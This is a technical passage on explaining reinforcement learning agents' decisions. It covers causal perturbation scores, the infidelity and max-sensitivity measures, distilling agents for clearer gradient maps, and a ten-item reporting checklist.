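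A change can also be too small to produce any score. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, score a feature by raising it by δ and measuring how far the action moves:

$$w_i = \frac{\big|A(s_i+\delta) - a\big|}{\delta}.$$

Here a is the original action and A is the action after the change. If the agent has only a few actions, a small δ usually doesn't change the action, so the score is zero, as it would be for a feature that the policy ignores. In their blackjack experiment, the player's hand scored zero at most steps when it was changed by one point, even though the hand is crucial to the decision. For a car that accelerates fully and then brakes fully, the scores were nonzero only during about 20 time steps around the switch.

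A larger δ gives nonzero scores in states farther from the switch, but it also lowers the peak, because the same change in action is divided by a larger number. Wang, Meng and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores computed with different δ. Reporting the smallest change in the feature that alters the action may be simpler. For a delivery robot that always takes the better action, that change is 0.2 at a charge of 0.1 and 0.01 at a charge of 0.29. If no realistic change alters the action, the researcher can say that the feature doesn't affect the choice by itself in that state.

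For discrete actions, they also measure the change in the Q-value, but their own counterexample shows that this score can mislead. The reward is 100S₂ + aS₁, where the action a lies between −1 and 1, so the best policy depends only on the sign of S₁. The Q-value score still ranks S₂ first. Subtracting the Q-value of a = −1 from that of a = 1 gives 2S₁, which depends only on S₁, as the best policy does.

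The method is causal because changing one feature also changes the features it influences. In Wang, Meng and colleagues' irrigation example, humidity affects the crop's weight, and both affect how much water the agent supplies. Raising humidity therefore changes the weight before the agent acts, whereas an ordinary saliency score is computed with the weight held fixed. The researcher has to know which features influence which, and Wang, Meng and colleagues expect difficulties with images.

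The car example again shows why hiding a feature from the policy and changing it in the environment can give different results. The policy uses only the distance to the end of the road, but the causal method gives the distance from the start an equally high score, because a car that has travelled farther is closer to the end. This score is correct for moving the car. It would be wrong for a fault in the sensor that reports the distance from the start, because the policy doesn't use that reading. Hiding the feature would test the effect of such a fault.

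### Infidelity and max-sensitivity

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proposed two numbers for judging scores. Infidelity is the average squared error when someone uses the scores φ to predict the effect of a random change I:

$$\text{INFD} = E_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Max-sensitivity is the most that the scores can change when the input moves by no more than r:

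$$\text{SENS} = \max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\big\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\big\|.$$

Lower is better for both. The table shows three possible scores for the robot's charge at x = 0.3. The first two result columns use changes in charge of plus or minus the given size, and the last uses r = 0.05.

| Score for charge | Infidelity, changes of 0.2 | Infidelity, changes of 0.001 | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (12.5) | 5.1 | Below 0.000001 | 12.2 |
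| Regression, half-width 0.3 (1.2) | Below 0.00001 | 0.00013 | 0.03 |
| Always zero | 0.06 | 0.00016 | 0 |

The gradient is best for tiny changes to the input and by far the worst for large ones, where even a score of zero does better. A low infidelity is therefore meaningful only with a description of the changes used to measure it, which should match the ones in the claim. A low max-sensitivity isn't enough on its own either, because a score that is always zero never changes.

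The 2019 paper argues that the right amount of smoothing can improve both measures, as it does here for changes of 0.2. Sarpong and Commey add that the real conflict is between accuracy at the explained state and accuracy averaged over the region around it. Both measures depend only on the network, so a score with very low infidelity for V could still be unrelated to the agent's choice or to the return the agent would lose.

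### Retraining the agent for clearer maps

Some researchers change the network instead of the score. *SmoothGrad* reported that adding noise to the training pictures also made a classifier's maps sharper. Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022) took a more direct approach with agents in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, aiming for the clarity of blur-based maps at the speed of gradients. In a driving simulator with a new camera image every 0.05 seconds, a blur-based map took 0.97 seconds to compute and a gradient map took 0.0021 seconds.

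They trained a new agent with two goals. It had to reproduce the old agent's action probabilities, and it paid a penalty for gradients on features to which the old agent's blur map gave less than 10% of the highest score. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,B_i \le 0.1} G_i \;+\; \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}\big),$$

where B is the old agent's blur map, G is the new agent's gradient map (both scaled to a maximum of 1), N is the number of features, α sets the balance, and the last factor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two agents' action probabilities.

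The new agents performed about as well as the old ones in a grid game, Breakout and the driving task. In the grid game, a red agent must fetch a green object, so Xing and colleagues labelled those two as important and the empty tiles as unimportant. The AUC for telling them apart rose from 0.840 with the old agent's plain gradients to 0.997 with the new agent's. Integrated gradients on the old agent reached 0.900 and blurring 0.989. The new agents also withstood deliberately misleading inputs better in both tasks where Xing and colleagues tested this.

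The comparison is biased towards the new method. Blur maps score empty areas at zero, so training penalised gradients on most empty tiles, and the test then gave higher scores for not having those gradients. The new map would probably also miss anything the blur map misses.

The choice of gradient adds another blind spot. Before scaling, the score for feature i is

$$\Big|\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\partial \pi(a\mid s)}{\partial s_i}\Big| .$$

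If left and right are equally likely and a feature moves probability from one to the other, the two terms cancel and the score is zero, even though the feature determines which way the agent goes.

More importantly, the clearer map describes a different agent. Two networks can have almost the same outputs on visited states and still have different gradients or respond differently to unusual screens. If the new agent replaces the old one, the map at least describes the agent in use, and the new agent's greater robustness may be a good reason to switch. If the old agent stays in service, the new agent's map is evidence about it only to the extent that the two respond alike. Hiding the same objects from each agent and comparing their actions would test this.

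### What to report

Sarpong and Commey's checklist, published in July 2026, has ten items. A study should state:

1. the model, its training and the exact output scored;
2. what counts as a feature, and any grouping, scaling or clipping before display;
3. the baseline;
4. what replaces a missing feature, or how the method samples nearby points;
5. the path or sampling scheme, including the number of steps;
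6. which axioms the method satisfies;
7. the approximation error, random seeds and variation between runs;
8. the result of a test with random weights or shuffled labels;
9. one measure of faithfulness, such as infidelity, and one of stability, such as max-sensitivity;
10. the known failures that could apply.

One of their two worked examples, a short paragraph, describes integrated gradients on an image classifier with a blurred baseline and 200 steps. It gives an integration error below 1%, a max-sensitivity of 0.18 for r = 0.02, and a warning about saturation. They offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

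The first five items also help when two methods disagree, which is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend checking that both methods use the same output and features, then comparing their baselines and treatment of missing features, and then measuring each method's approximation error. A disagreement is worth reporting only if it remains after these checks. A gradient and a Shapley value for the robot's charge, for instance, should differ because they measure different things.

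The checklist covers predictive models in general, so a study of an agent also needs to report the action gap, the return after hiding a feature, and the agent's behaviour in a changed environment. None of the ten items includes these, and researchers could satisfy all ten with a score for V and still give the wrong reason for an action. They should also report which states they explain and how they chose them, since a few states near a threshold can dominate an average.
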